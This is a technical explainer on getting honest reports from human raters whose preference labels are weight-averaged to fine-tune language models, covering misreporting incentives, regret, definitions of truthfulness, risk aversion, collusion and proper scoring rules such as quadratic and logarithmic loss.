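# Honest reporting in repeated weighted aggregation of human preference feedback

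## Preference feedback, weighted averages and the reason to misreport

Preference feedback is a person's judgment about which of two responses from an AI system is better. Companies collect these judgments from many people to train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The people disagree, and some judge better than others. A developer can therefore take a weighted average of their answers, and raise or lower each person's weight as it learns who tends to be right. But if someone can get more weight by answering slightly dishonestly, they may do so, and the developer then trains the model on answers that don't reflect what people think. Researchers look for weighting rules under which each person does best by answering honestly. They draw on the study of forecasting and on mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for people who act in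 their own interest.

### How comparisons train a language model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes afterwards, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, people rank different outputs of the model. Second, where several people ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer fits a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses more often.

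The reward model usually learns from pairs, with a loss that *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets out. If the preferred response scores R₁ and the other one R₂, the loss on that pair is

loss = −log σ(R₁ − R₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69, and a lead of 2 for the preferred response brings it down to about 0.13, so training pushes the two scores apart in the direction the raters chose. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It applies the same kind of loss to the language model itself, and in place of a score it uses how much more likely the model is to produce a response than a fixed reference model is. With either method, a wrong label pushes the model the wrong way.

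Developers still hire people for this work. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the model's training material and adds that Anthropic may train on chats when users send feedback through the thumbs or feedback buttons. OpenAI lists AI trainers, red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults), employees and consenting users as its sources in a privacy document. Language models now do some of the judging too.

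Developers have published less about how they handle differences between raters. Coyne recounts two early cases, both from 2022. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff for applicants. Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a few whose work was very poor. *PLLuM* (2025) reports that its Polish developers let annotators start only after their agreement with expert labels met a threshold. These decisions determine who may take part, but everyone who stays has equal weight.

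No public document shows a large developer revising its raters' weights by their accuracy, but this is weak evidence about what happens inside the companies. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found few details on how developers select and train annotators. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which draws on his audit, major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, described plain averaging as current practice and believed they were the first to study repeated mechanisms of this kind for handling strategic raters in fine-tuning.

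Some research methods use unequal weights. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to those whose labels conflict with the preferences the model is learning. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) scales the DPO loss on each comparison by how strongly reliable annotators agree about it, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's part of the reward-model loss by a consistency score. Outside language models, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a pipeline that automatically updates annotators' weights over time. The practice is therefore plausible, though it is not yet visible at the large developers.

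### One round in three stages

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) sets out a template for a round with N raters. In one example, a navigation service asks whether Route A is congested between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m. and offers two responses, one saying the road is congested and the other saying it is clear.

Each rater i has a belief qᵢ, the probability he privately assigns to the first response turning out to be the preferred one, which here means the correct one. In the first stage, he sends the system a report rᵢ, also between 0 and 1, which may differ from qᵢ.

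In the second stage the system combines the reports. It keeps a weight wᵢ for each rater, equal to 1 for everybody at the start, and computes

A = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

with both sums running over all N raters. Take three raters with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5 who report 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. The top sum is 0.6 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 1.15, the bottom one is 2, and A is 0.575. A rater's share, sᵢ = wᵢ / Σ wⱼ, is the fraction of the average that he controls, here one half for the first rater and a quarter for each of the others. Doubling every weight would leave the shares and A as they were. The system stores A as the preference label for that pair and updates the language model by DPO.

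In the third stage, the system receives the outcome y, which is 1 if the first response was the preferred one and 0 if it was not. Hao and Duan give the example of traffic, where California's transport department measures flow with nearly 40,000 detectors in the road surface and releases the data to outside platforms only after a delay. The system then applies its update rule, the formula that turns this round's reports and outcomes into next round's weights, and a new round begins. A real round includes many comparisons (Hao and Duan's simulations use 20), but one is enough to show the incentives.

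The loop predates language models, and computer scientists study it as prediction with expert advice. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) extends the standard version to experts who may report something other than what they believe. The paper was motivated by FiveThirtyEight, a website that averaged election polls and weighted pollsters partly by past performance. The site published its pollster ratings, and a pollster with a poor rating could lose business. The paper therefore treats weight as a measure of credibility that an expert would want for its own sake.

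### A rule under which honesty loses

The full set of rules for what raters may report, how the system combines the reports, and how the weights change is what economists call a mechanism. A rater's belief is his private information, meaning that he knows it and the system has no access to it. His strategy specifies a report for every belief he might hold, and honesty is the strategy of always setting r equal to q.

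Hao and Duan give a small example of a mechanism that fails, with one comparison and one round. The rater's next weight is 1 if his report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is further off but within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This rule looks reasonable because a closer report never earns less weight. The table shows the expected weight for every report that a rater who believes 0.6 could make, assuming he wants to maximize that weight.

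| Report r | Weight if y = 1 | Weight if y = 0 | Expected weight at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| between 0.5 and 0.8 (honest: 0.6) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| between 0.2 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

An honest report of 0.6 earns 0.5 with probability 0.6, so 0.3 in expectation. Exaggerating to 0.8 or more doubles that. Hao and Duan discuss only this exaggeration, but the rest of the table shows worse problems with the rule. A rater also earns more than by being honest if they feign complete ignorance with a report of 0.5, or if they report 0.2 or less, which backs the response they think *less* likely.

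The same arithmetic applies to other beliefs. A rater whose belief is above 0.5 does best by reporting at least 0.8, and one whose belief is below 0.5 does best by reporting at most 0.2. Honesty is therefore optimal only for raters who are already that confident or who are at exactly 0.5. Raters at 0.55 and 0.8 may both report 0.8, so the system cannot tell them apart. If all raters believe 0.55, the honest average is 0.55, close to a coin toss, but the exaggerated average is at least 0.8, and the model is trained on a label more confident than any of the raters.

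A rater's best response is the strategy he expects to benefit him most, given what the other raters do. Under the threshold rule, their reports don't affect his next weight, so exaggeration is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a best response whatever they report.

Under other mechanisms, a rater's best report depends on what the others report. Suppose the system never saw an outcome and gave weight to raters for agreeing with the majority. If everybody else reports 1, a rater does best to report 1 as well, even if he believes 0.3. Everyone reporting 1 is then an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, and so is everyone reporting 0. Hao and Duan make a version of this criticism of expectation-maximisation, a common crowdsourcing method that estimates the true answers and the workers' reliability together from the reports alone. They argue that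 workers can look reliable by siding with the majority.

The threshold rule's problem comes from its steps. A designer can avoid it by using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the report equals the belief.

### Regret

Honest reports are of little use if the system gives them the wrong weights. The standard yardstick here is regret, the system's total loss minus that of the best single rater in hindsight. With squared error as the loss, and t counting the rounds from 1 to T,

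regret = Σₜ (Aₜ − yₜ)² − minᵢ Σₜ (qᵢₜ − yₜ)²

The second term uses the rater who turned out to have the smallest total loss, whom nobody could have identified at the start. It is calculated from that rater's beliefs, whereas A is calculated from reports. Roughgarden and Schrijvers insist on this distinction. A system could match the best *reported* forecasts and still do badly if the reports were distorted, because it would never have received the raters' good information.

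Suppose two raters have equal weights that never change. The first is always certain and always right, and the second always says 0.5. The average is then 0.75 when the outcome is 1 and 0.25 when it is 0, so the system loses 0.0625 every round while the best rater loses nothing. Regret is 6.25 after 100 rounds and 62.5 after 1,000, so the average per round stays at 0.0625. This is linear regret, and Hao and Duan (2024) prove that plain averaging can produce it. Regret is sublinear if its average per round goes to zero. If regret equaled the square root of the number of rounds, it would be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, and the average per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

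Fixed weights also show that honesty and low regret are separate requirements. If weights never change, raters cannot gain weight by lying, which removes this particular incentive to misreport. But the system also cannot give more weight to raters who prove more accurate. The design problem is to adjust weights for accuracy without restoring that incentive.

### Evidence that people misreport

The best-known example of misreporting comes from weather forecasting. Roughgarden and Schrijvers, citing 2008 work by Bickel and Kim, describe a "wet bias" among forecasters who serve the public: they deliberately overstate low chances of rain, so that a 5% chance may become 25%. For paid crowd work, Hao and Duan cite studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which a substantial number of workers lied about their demographics, experience or devices in screening questions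 to get better-paid tasks.

Both cases show people misreporting when they benefit from it, but neither involves raters manipulating a weight based on accuracy. Hao and Duan present the wet bias as an attempt to influence a platform's final forecast, whereas Roughgarden and Schrijvers attribute it to people's dislike of being surprised by rain, which gives forecasters a motive to please their audience. The Mechanical Turk workers lied about themselves, not about a probability. These cases suggest that some raters would exploit a rule like the threshold rule if they understood it, though how many would work it out is an open empirical question.

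### Two readings of "preference feedback"

Road detectors can settle the traffic question, so a rater who reports 0.6 is making a forecast. If the system instead shows him two wedding toasts and asks which he likes better, no later event can prove him wrong. By answering 0.6, he reports how much he favours the first toast, and so tells the developer how he would like the model to write.

Developers often ask reviewers for judgments that can be checked and judgments that mostly cannot at the same time. For example, Anthropic lists quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy among the criteria on which human reviewers evaluate responses, in a notice on model training. Accuracy can be checked in a way that quality mostly cannot.

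Coyne describes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to new examples, in which case the designers can check the annotators' labels against their own. They may supply evidence about some fact. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how the model should behave. The forecasting reading fits the first two roles fairly well but not the third. When asked about community standards, a rater can predict what most people would find offensive or give his own reaction as one member of the sample.

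The meaning of accuracy depends on whether raters are speaking for themselves. If they are, Coyne argues, a developer should not validate them by their agreement with each other or with the designers' labels, because disagreement may simply reflect the variety of views in the population. Lowering the weights of "inaccurate" raters would then reduce the influence of people with unusual tastes.

It also changes what a rater stands to gain. A forecaster who cares about his weight can gain only through the update rule, but someone who wants the model to behave in a certain way gains from the average itself, in the current round, even if the weights never move. Hao and Duan's 2024 paper gives the example of a user who rates a response 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards his real opinion. Yet they define the rater's objective as his total weight over all rounds, which leaves out this immediate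 gain. A rater with a stake in the result might give up some future weight to move the current label. The outcome in the 2024 paper was also the preference that customers turned out to have. In the 2026 version it is a physical fact, such as the state of a road, which suits the forecasting reading much better.

A designer who wants honest forecasts can rely on the theory of scoring probabilities. When raters instead state what they want, the relevant theory is collective choice, with tools such as medians and payments. A proof that raters will forecast honestly does not show that they will state their preferences honestly, or vice versa.

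## Stating exactly what "truthful" requires

Whether a mechanism is truthful depends on what its raters want. A rule can make honesty optimal for a rater who cares about his weight but still reward lying by one who cares about his share. Published definitions of truthfulness for weighted forecasters differ in what the rater maximises, how far ahead he looks, what the other raters may do, and whether lying must leave him worse off.

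### The definitions in one notation

For a single rater, let w(t) and s(t) be his weight and share in round t. The system fixes both before he reports in that round, so his report in round t can first change w(t+1) and s(t+1). His belief is q, as before. If V is the thing he values, the mechanism is truthful when, for every report r between 0 and 1,

E[V if he reports q] ≥ E[V if he reports r]

where E is the average over the two outcomes, giving y = 1 the probability q. The definitions differ mainly in V.

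For Roughgarden and Schrijvers, V is the next weight, w(t+1). In the mechanisms they study, the system multiplies a rater's old weight by a factor that depends only on his own report and the outcome. He can no longer change the old weight, so he maximises the expected factor. Roughgarden and Schrijvers call an update rule incentive-compatible, the economists' word for truthful, if the honest report is a best response in every round, and strictly incentive-compatible if it is the only best response.

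Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, take V to be the rater's next share, s(t+1). They argue that reputation is relative, since doubling everybody's weight gives nobody more influence. A rater's share depends on what the others report even when his weight does not, so the truthfulness inequality must hold for every belief, every set of reports by the others, and every history of past reports and outcomes. They show that a standard update, which Roughgarden and Schrijvers had proved truthful when raters care about weights, can reward misreporting when raters care about shares.

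Freeman and colleagues add a version for forward-looking raters. V is now the rater's share in some later round, and honesty in every round until then must do at least as well as any other series of reports. Because this must hold for each later round separately, it also covers a rater who values the sum of his future shares, or one who cares more about earlier rounds than later ones.

Hao and Duan define V as the sum of a rater's weights, w(1) + … + w(T), and describe it as the rater's long-term influence or payment.

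| Definition | What the rater maximises | Horizon | Reports by others | Must honesty be strictly best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughgarden and Schrijvers | Expected w(t+1) | Next round | Any; they cannot affect w(t+1) | Only in the "strict" version |
| Freeman and colleagues, myopic | Expected s(t+1) | Next round | Any, after any history | No |
| Freeman and colleagues, forward-looking | Expected share in each later round | All later rounds | Any fixed series, after any history | No |
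| Hao and Duan, 2024 | Expected sum of weights; the inequality counts only w(3) to w(T) | All T rounds | Any | No |
| Hao and Duan, 2026 | Expected w(1) + … + w(T) | All T rounds | Any | No |

All of these definitions require more than honesty in equilibrium, where each rater is honest only because he expects the others to be. Hao and Duan's inequality leaves the other raters' reports arbitrary, even though they call their model a dynamic Bayesian game, a term usually associated with equilibrium. An appendix to the 2026 paper also rejects a rival method because honesty is not a dominant strategy under it.

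### Ties between honesty and lying

Four of the five rows allow ties, so fixed weights satisfy the weak form of every definition. Under fixed weights, a rater has no reason either to lie or to be honest, so answering at random is also a best response.

This affects the regret results because Hao and Duan's proof starts by replacing every report with the belief behind it, which is valid only if a rater with several equally good reports picks the honest one. Their rule is stricter than their definition requires, since a misreport lowers the expected next weight by α·w(t)·(r − q)², which is positive whenever r differs from q. The text of the 2026 paper accordingly states that any deviation causes a strict loss, although the formal inequality is weak.

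A strict incentive to report truthfully can still be weak. For five raters and 500 rounds, Hao and Duan's theorem sets the step size α at about 0.05. A rater who misreports by 0.1 then loses about 0.05% of his next weight and, because the weight updates are multiplicative, about the same fraction of every later weight. A rater who wants to finish quickly might accept that loss.

### The last round

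In Hao and Duan's model, the rater values the sum of weights through w(T). The report in round T can change only w(T+1), so any report in that round is as good for the rater as the honest one. They nevertheless state in their proposition that the rater chooses the honest report in every round, including the last.

The gap is easiest to see with few rounds. If T is 2, the rater values w(1) + w(2), and only his first report matters. If T is 1, he values w(1), which is 1 whatever he does. Yet Hao and Duan's threshold example has T = 1, and it works only because they count w(2), which their general formula leaves out.

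The 2024 paper has the same problem in a slightly different form. In that version, Hao and Duan make no update after round T, so w(T+1) does not exist. The inequality in their definition also starts at w(3), while their stated utility starts at w(1). This looks like an indexing slip. It does little harm in a long process, because the first report still affects w(3) through w(2), but with only two rounds the inequality has no terms to compare.

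The lack of consequences in the last round does not remove the incentive in earlier rounds, as it does in some repeated games, where the incentive disappears round by round back to the start. Here the report in round T − 1 still determines w(T), whatever the rater plans to do afterwards. The last round also adds little regret, since the system can lose at most 1 in any round and the regret bound is about 60 for five raters and 500 rounds.

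The final round may still matter in practice, because a round can be a large batch. Hao and Duan's fine-tuning experiment had only 20 rounds of 20,000 training items each, so careless reports in the last one would affect a twentieth of the data. Influence is also concentrated by then. In their 500-round simulation, the most accurate of five raters ends with a share above 0.9, so he nearly controls the last batch of labels when his reports can no longer affect his weight.

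The fix is to have the rater's objective run from w(2) to w(T+1). Dropping w(1) doesn't change the rater's incentives, because it is a constant. The 2026 mechanism already computes w(T+1), and with this change the rater loses α·w(T)·(r − q)² in expectation by reporting dishonestly in the last round, as in any other round.

However, the rater must care about w(T+1). A developer could pay a bonus that depends on it, publish it, or carry it over to the next project. The developer could also hide which round is the last, but Hao and Duan set α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), so a rater who knows α and the number of raters can solve for T. Keeping α secret would not weaken the incentive to report honestly, because the best report is the same for every α. But it would hide T only if raters could not see their weights, since a rater can work out α from his report, the outcome, and his weight before and after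 the round.

### Approximate truthfulness

A mechanism that misses exact truthfulness may come close, and there are two ways to measure how close. The first is a bound on the gain from lying, often called ε-incentive compatibility:

E[V if he reports r] − E[V if he reports q] ≤ ε, for every r

The second is a bound on distance. If r* is any report that is best for the rater, then |r* − q| ≤ δ.

A rater may gain little by lying and still report something far from his belief. Roughgarden and Schrijvers consider a rater with belief 0.49 under a rule that multiplies his weight by 1 − α|r − y|. His expected loss is 0.4998 if he is honest and 0.49 if he reports 0, so he reports 0. With a weight of 1 and α = 0.1, the lie gains him less than 0.001. The rule is nearly truthful if measured by the gain from lying, yet the rater reports certainty when he believes the odds are almost even.

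With quadratic loss, a small distance between the best report and the belief guarantees a small gain from misreporting. If the best report is 0.86 and the belief is 0.9, the rater gains only α·w(t)·0.0016 by misreporting. Hao and Duan bound both the distance and the gain when the system sometimes records outcomes wrongly. If the error rate is at most e, the best report lies within e of the belief, and the total gain from misreporting over T rounds is at most of the order of e²√T. Freeman and colleagues found cases in which a forward-looking rater could gain a negligible amount by misreporting under their main algorithm. In 2020 they left open whether some general ε covers all such cases.

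A developer who needs good labels should prefer the bound on distance. If every report is within δ of the belief behind it, then for given weights the average A is within δ of the honest average. A bound on gain helps only if raters will not lie to gain less than ε, which is plausible when finding the best lie takes work. Freeman and colleagues point out that raters facing an untruthful algorithm have to reason about its details and about everyone else's reports, which is unnecessary with a truthful one.

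### Dominant-strategy, ex post and Bayesian versions

Economists classify truthful mechanisms by what a person must assume about the others for honesty to be the best choice. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive-compatible if honesty is a best response whatever the others do. It is ex post incentive-compatible if honesty is a best response when the others are honest, whatever their private information is, so nobody would change their report after learning that information. It is Bayesian incentive-compatible if honesty is best on average, given a person's beliefs about the others' information and assuming the others report honestly.

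"Ex post" here means after learning the other raters' information, not after learning the outcome. Once a road turns out to be congested, every rater wishes he had reported 1, and no scoring method can prevent that.

When other people's information has no bearing on a person's own interests, the dominant-strategy and ex post versions are equivalent, because honest reports from the others could take any value. In forecasting, the two can differ because one rater's information tells another something about the outcome. In the inequality of Freeman and colleagues, "whatever the others report" means that the others' reports can take any value while the probability of y = 1 stays at q. But a real rater who believed 0.6 and then saw two well-informed colleagues report 0.95 would revise his belief, perhaps to 0.85, and wish he had reported that instead. The mechanism is therefore not ex post incentive-compatible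 when judged by the raters' pooled information.

Holding q fixed is reasonable if raters report simultaneously, because a rater cannot react to reports he has not seen. If he does see them first, the definition applies to his revised belief, and honesty means reporting 0.85. He still has no reason to lie, but his report partly repeats information already in his colleagues' reports.

Even with simultaneous reports, the fixed belief can hide a problem. Suppose a system applies quadratic loss with step size α, but doubles a rater's step size whenever a second rater reports more than 0.5. For any fixed report by the second rater, a rater with belief 0.6 does best to report 0.6, so the rule passes the test for every set of reports. Now suppose he thinks the second rater always knows the answer. The doubled penalty then applies exactly when y = 1, and he minimises

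0.6 × 2(1 − r)² + 0.4 × r²

The minimum is at r = 0.75. He exaggerates under a rule that satisfies the formal condition for truthfulness.

The published rules avoid this problem over a single round. Hao and Duan's weight depends only on the rater's own reports and the outcomes, so his beliefs about what the others know don't matter. In Freeman and colleagues' main algorithm, the others' losses enter the next share as a separate term that he cannot influence. A reviewer of a new rule should check for this problem, because a proof that fixes both the rater's belief and the others' reports will not reveal it.

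The forward-looking definition also holds the other raters' *future* reports fixed, so it does not cover a rater whose colleagues would respond to his reports in later rounds, for instance by retaliating.

### Collusion

Roughgarden and Schrijvers also define truthfulness for groups, requiring that no group of raters can raise its members' total expected weight by misreporting together. They prove that any rule that is truthful for individuals meets this condition, because the total is a sum of separate terms and each member maximises his own by being honest.

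The result depends on calculating each member's expected weight from his own belief. Take two raters with weight 1 and beliefs 0.4 and 0.8, under quadratic loss with α = 0.5. If both are honest, their weights add up to 1.80 when y = 1 and 1.60 when y = 0. If both report 0.6, the totals are 1.84 and 1.64, so the pair gains 0.04 either way. Under the definition, however, they are worse off. Their total expected weight falls from 1.80 to 1.76, because each rater expects a lower weight from reporting 0.6 than from reporting his own belief.

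If weight brings only influence, two raters who disagree cannot share the surplus, and the definition is adequate. But if the developer pays by weight, they can split the money so that both gain whatever happens. The theorem therefore does not protect against side payments between raters who disagree.

### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, a standard theorem of mechanism design, if a mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, another mechanism can achieve the same outcome with people reporting their private information honestly. The proof constructs a mechanism that takes people's honest reports and applies the strategies they would have used in the original mechanism, including any misreporting.

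With the threshold rule, for instance, a designer could ask raters for their beliefs, replace anything above 0.5 with 0.9 and anything below with 0.1, and then apply the old rule to the new numbers. Nobody would then gain by exaggerating. But the labels would be as crude as before, and honesty would be only weakly best, since a rater whose belief is 0.55 would do just as well by reporting 0.99.

The principle therefore lets a designer consider only truthful mechanisms without missing anything an untruthful one could achieve. It does not guarantee that a truthful mechanism will have low regret, and it assumes the designer can change both how the system combines reports and how it updates weights. Roughgarden and Schrijvers study systems that use the reports as given, so a system that replaced the reports before using them would fall outside that class. They also prove separate performance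 limits for truthful and untruthful rules.

### Raters who dislike risk

All of the definitions use expected values, so they treat a guaranteed weight of 0.5 as equal to an even chance of 0 or 1. Hao and Duan say that their results hold for any increasing function of the *expected* total weight. This adds little, because whatever maximises a number also maximises any increasing function of it, such as its square root. Economists usually model a risk-averse person as maximising the expected value of the square root, or a similar function, of the outcome. Hao and Duan exclude such utilities and call the extension to them inherently difficult, because each report alters all later weights.

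In a single round, a risk-averse rater would move his report towards 0.5, making the label less confident than he is. Suppose he receives 1 − (r − y)² dollars, which corresponds to α = 1, and his utility is the square root of the payment. He believes that y = 1 with probability 0.8. An honest report pays $0.96 if y = 1 and $0.36 if y = 0. He prefers to report about 0.74, which pays $0.93 or $0.45, because the higher payment when y = 0 matters more to him than the slight fall in the average payment, from $0.84 to $0.836.

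Smaller step sizes weaken the effect. If the same rater values his next weight by its square root, he reports about 0.77 at α = 0.5 but 0.797 at α = 0.05, where his weight barely changes in one round. Risk aversion becomes a practical concern when a developer turns small differences in weight into large differences in pay.

Some rewards encourage the opposite mistake. Freeman and colleagues describe the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team that rewarded its top 2% of forecasters with perks such as paid conference travel. A forecaster just below such a cutoff has little to lose from a bold report and may need one to reach it.

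The usual remedy is a lottery for a fixed prize, in which a better score raises the chance of winning. With only two possible results, anyone who maximises expected utility wants the highest chance of the prize, however much he likes or dislikes risk. For Hao and Duan's rule, the developer could hold one draw at the end and set the rater's chance of winning to

[w(2) + … + w(T+1)] / T

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, so this is a valid probability. A rater who wants the prize maximises the expected sum of weights, which is the objective the theory assumes. Since the sum includes w(T+1), the draw also gives him a reason to be honest in the last round. However, raters must understand and trust the draw, and it won't motivate honesty in a rater who cares more about influencing the model than about winning the prize.

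Freeman and colleagues' main setting already contains a lottery, because the system follows one rater per round, chosen at random with probability equal to his share. A rater who only wants to be chosen next round maximises that probability whatever his attitude to risk. If the system averages the reports instead, his share determines how much influence he has, and his attitude to risk can again affect his report.

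## Choosing a score that rewards honest probabilities

The report that maximizes a rater's expected weight in the next round depends on how the system scores reports against outcomes. Such scores come from weather forecasting. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy with first clearly stating the modern condition for such a score, in 1956.

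### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a number S(r, y) to every combination of report and outcome. If higher scores are better, a rater with belief q who reports r expects

q·S(r, 1) + (1 − q)·S(r, 0)

The rule is proper if, for every belief q, reporting r = q gives at least as high an expected score as any other report. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also treat higher scores as better, while Waghmare and Ziegel treat the score as a penalty to minimize, as most recent papers do. Switching between the two conventions only flips the sign of the score. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change which report is best.

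Quadratic loss, (r − y)², is strictly proper. A rater with belief q expects a loss of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from the rater's uncertainty, and he cannot reduce it by changing his report. The term (r − q)² is zero if he reports honestly and positive otherwise. If he believes the probability is 0.7, he expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.25 by reporting 0.9.

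Some familiar scoring methods fall short of this. One is to grade raters by the percentage of comparisons they get right, counting a report above 0.5 as a vote for the first response. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score and classify it as proper but not strictly proper. A rater who gives the first response a probability of 0.6 expects a score of 0.6 from any report above 0.5, so he has no reason to report whether he is nearly certain or only leaning one way.

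Rescaling can also make a proper rule improper. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecaster would make. The divisor can depend on the outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the skill score based on quadratic loss, they cite a 1973 result by Allan Murphy that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. A developer who wants to correct for the difficulty of a comparison can avoid the problem by subtracting a baseline the rater cannot affect.

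### The convex curve behind a proper rule

All proper rules have the same geometric structure. On a graph of the rater's expected score against his belief q, each possible report r is a straight line from S(r, 0) at q = 0 to S(r, 1) at q = 1. The rater picks the report whose line is highest at his belief.

Under a proper rule, the line for the report r = q is the highest at q. An honest rater's expected score, G(q), therefore follows the top edge of all the lines. The top edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning it may run straight or bend upwards but never downwards.

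The argument also works in reverse. Start with any convex curve G and give each report r the line that touches the curve at r. A convex curve never falls below a line that touches it in this way. At belief q, the line for the honest report touches the curve, and all the other lines pass through or below that point. Honesty is therefore a best response. The two ends of each line give the scores:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r)

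S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the line. If G has no straight stretches, each line touches it only once and the rule is strictly proper. The vertical gap at q between the curve and the line for r is the rater's expected loss from misreporting. McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage found this characterisation, and Gneiting and Raftery gave it a rigorous form that allows a score of minus infinity for being certain and wrong.

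This gives a quick way to test a new rule, which is to plot an honest rater's expected score against the rater's belief and check that the curve is convex. The threshold rule that rewarded exaggeration fails this test. Under it, honest raters with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 both expect a weight of 0.3, but one with a belief of 0.5 expects 0.5. The curve rises in the middle, so it isn't convex and the rule cannot be proper. A rule that passes the test is proper only if its individual scores also match the formulas above.

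A designer can also build proper rules from bets. Suppose tickets that pay $1 if y = 1 are available at every price from $0 to $1, and the system buys the rater every ticket priced below his report r. A ticket priced at c brings him an expected profit of q − c, so he wants exactly the tickets priced below q, and he gets them by reporting q. If the prices are evenly spread, his total profit is ry − r²/2, which is half the quadratic score apart from a term that depends only on y. A 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, shows that every proper rule for a binary outcome has this form, given mild continuity conditions. The rules differ in how many tickets there are at each price. With the zero-one score, all the tickets are priced at 0.5, so the score cannot distinguish between reports on the same side of 0.5.

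### Quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores

The table shows three strictly proper rules, written as rewards. For y = 0, the formula is the same with 1 − r in place of r. The last three columns show how much a rater with a belief of 0.9 expects to lose by reporting a different probability.

| Rule | Score if y = 1 | Honest expected score G(q) | Reporting 0.75 | Reporting 0.99 | Reporting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
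| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − r)² | 1 − q(1 − q) | 0.0225 | 0.0081 | 0.0100 |
| Logarithmic | ln r | q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) | 0.072 | 0.144 | Infinite |
| Spherical | r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) | √(q² + (1 − q)²) | 0.0201 | 0.0046 | 0.0055 |

The scale of the quadratic rule varies between papers. Roughgarden and Schrijvers's version of the Brier score is 1 − 2(r − y)². The factor of 2 leaves the best report unchanged but doubles the expected score lost by misreporting.

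Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss from misreporting depends only on the distance between report and belief. Someone who believes 0.9 and reports 0.8 expects to lose as much as someone who believes 0.8 and reports 0.9. Savage showed that, for two possible outcomes, only the quadratic rule and its rescaled versions have this symmetry. The logarithmic rule penalizes unjustified certainty very heavily, because a report of 1 scores minus infinity if the outcome is 0.

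All three rules reward honesty, but they can rank honest raters differently. Suppose the first response is preferred 90% of the time, and two raters sincerely believe the probability is 0.75 and 0.99. On average, the quadratic and spherical rules give a better score to the rater who says 0.99, while the logarithmic rule gives a better score to the one who says 0.75. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so a developer has to decide which mistakes matter most.

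### From scores to weight updates

In the updates that Roughgarden and Schrijvers study, a positive factor f multiplies each rater's weight:

w(t+1) = f(r, y)·w(t)

They prove that this update is truthful for expected next weight exactly when f is a proper scoring rule, and strictly truthful exactly when f is strictly proper. The proof is short. A rater with belief q expects a next weight of

w(t)·[q·f(r, 1) + (1 − q)·f(r, 0)]

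Since w(t) is fixed, the rater maximises the bracketed term, which is his expected score under the rule f. If f is proper, an honest report maximises this score whatever he believes. If f is not proper, there is some belief for which a dishonest report has a higher expected score, and a rater with that belief will misreport.

Choosing a truthful update of this kind therefore means choosing a convex curve. The factor must stay positive, which rules out the usual logarithmic score because it has no lower limit. A developer could still use it by accepting only reports between 0.01 and 0.99. The score then never falls below about −4.6, and the factor stays positive, whether it is 1 + 0.2 ln r (if y = 1) or 1 + 0.2 ln(1 − r) (if y = 0). Raters whose beliefs fall outside that range would report the nearest limit.

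For quadratic loss, the factor is

f(r, y) = 1 − α(r − y)²

which is a rescaled quadratic score and therefore strictly proper. It is also a standard update in the study of learning from experts, and Hao and Duan apply it over many rounds. The formula printed in Roughgarden and Schrijvers's corollary squares the whole factor by mistake, which would make 0 the best report for everyone, but their proof uses the correct version.

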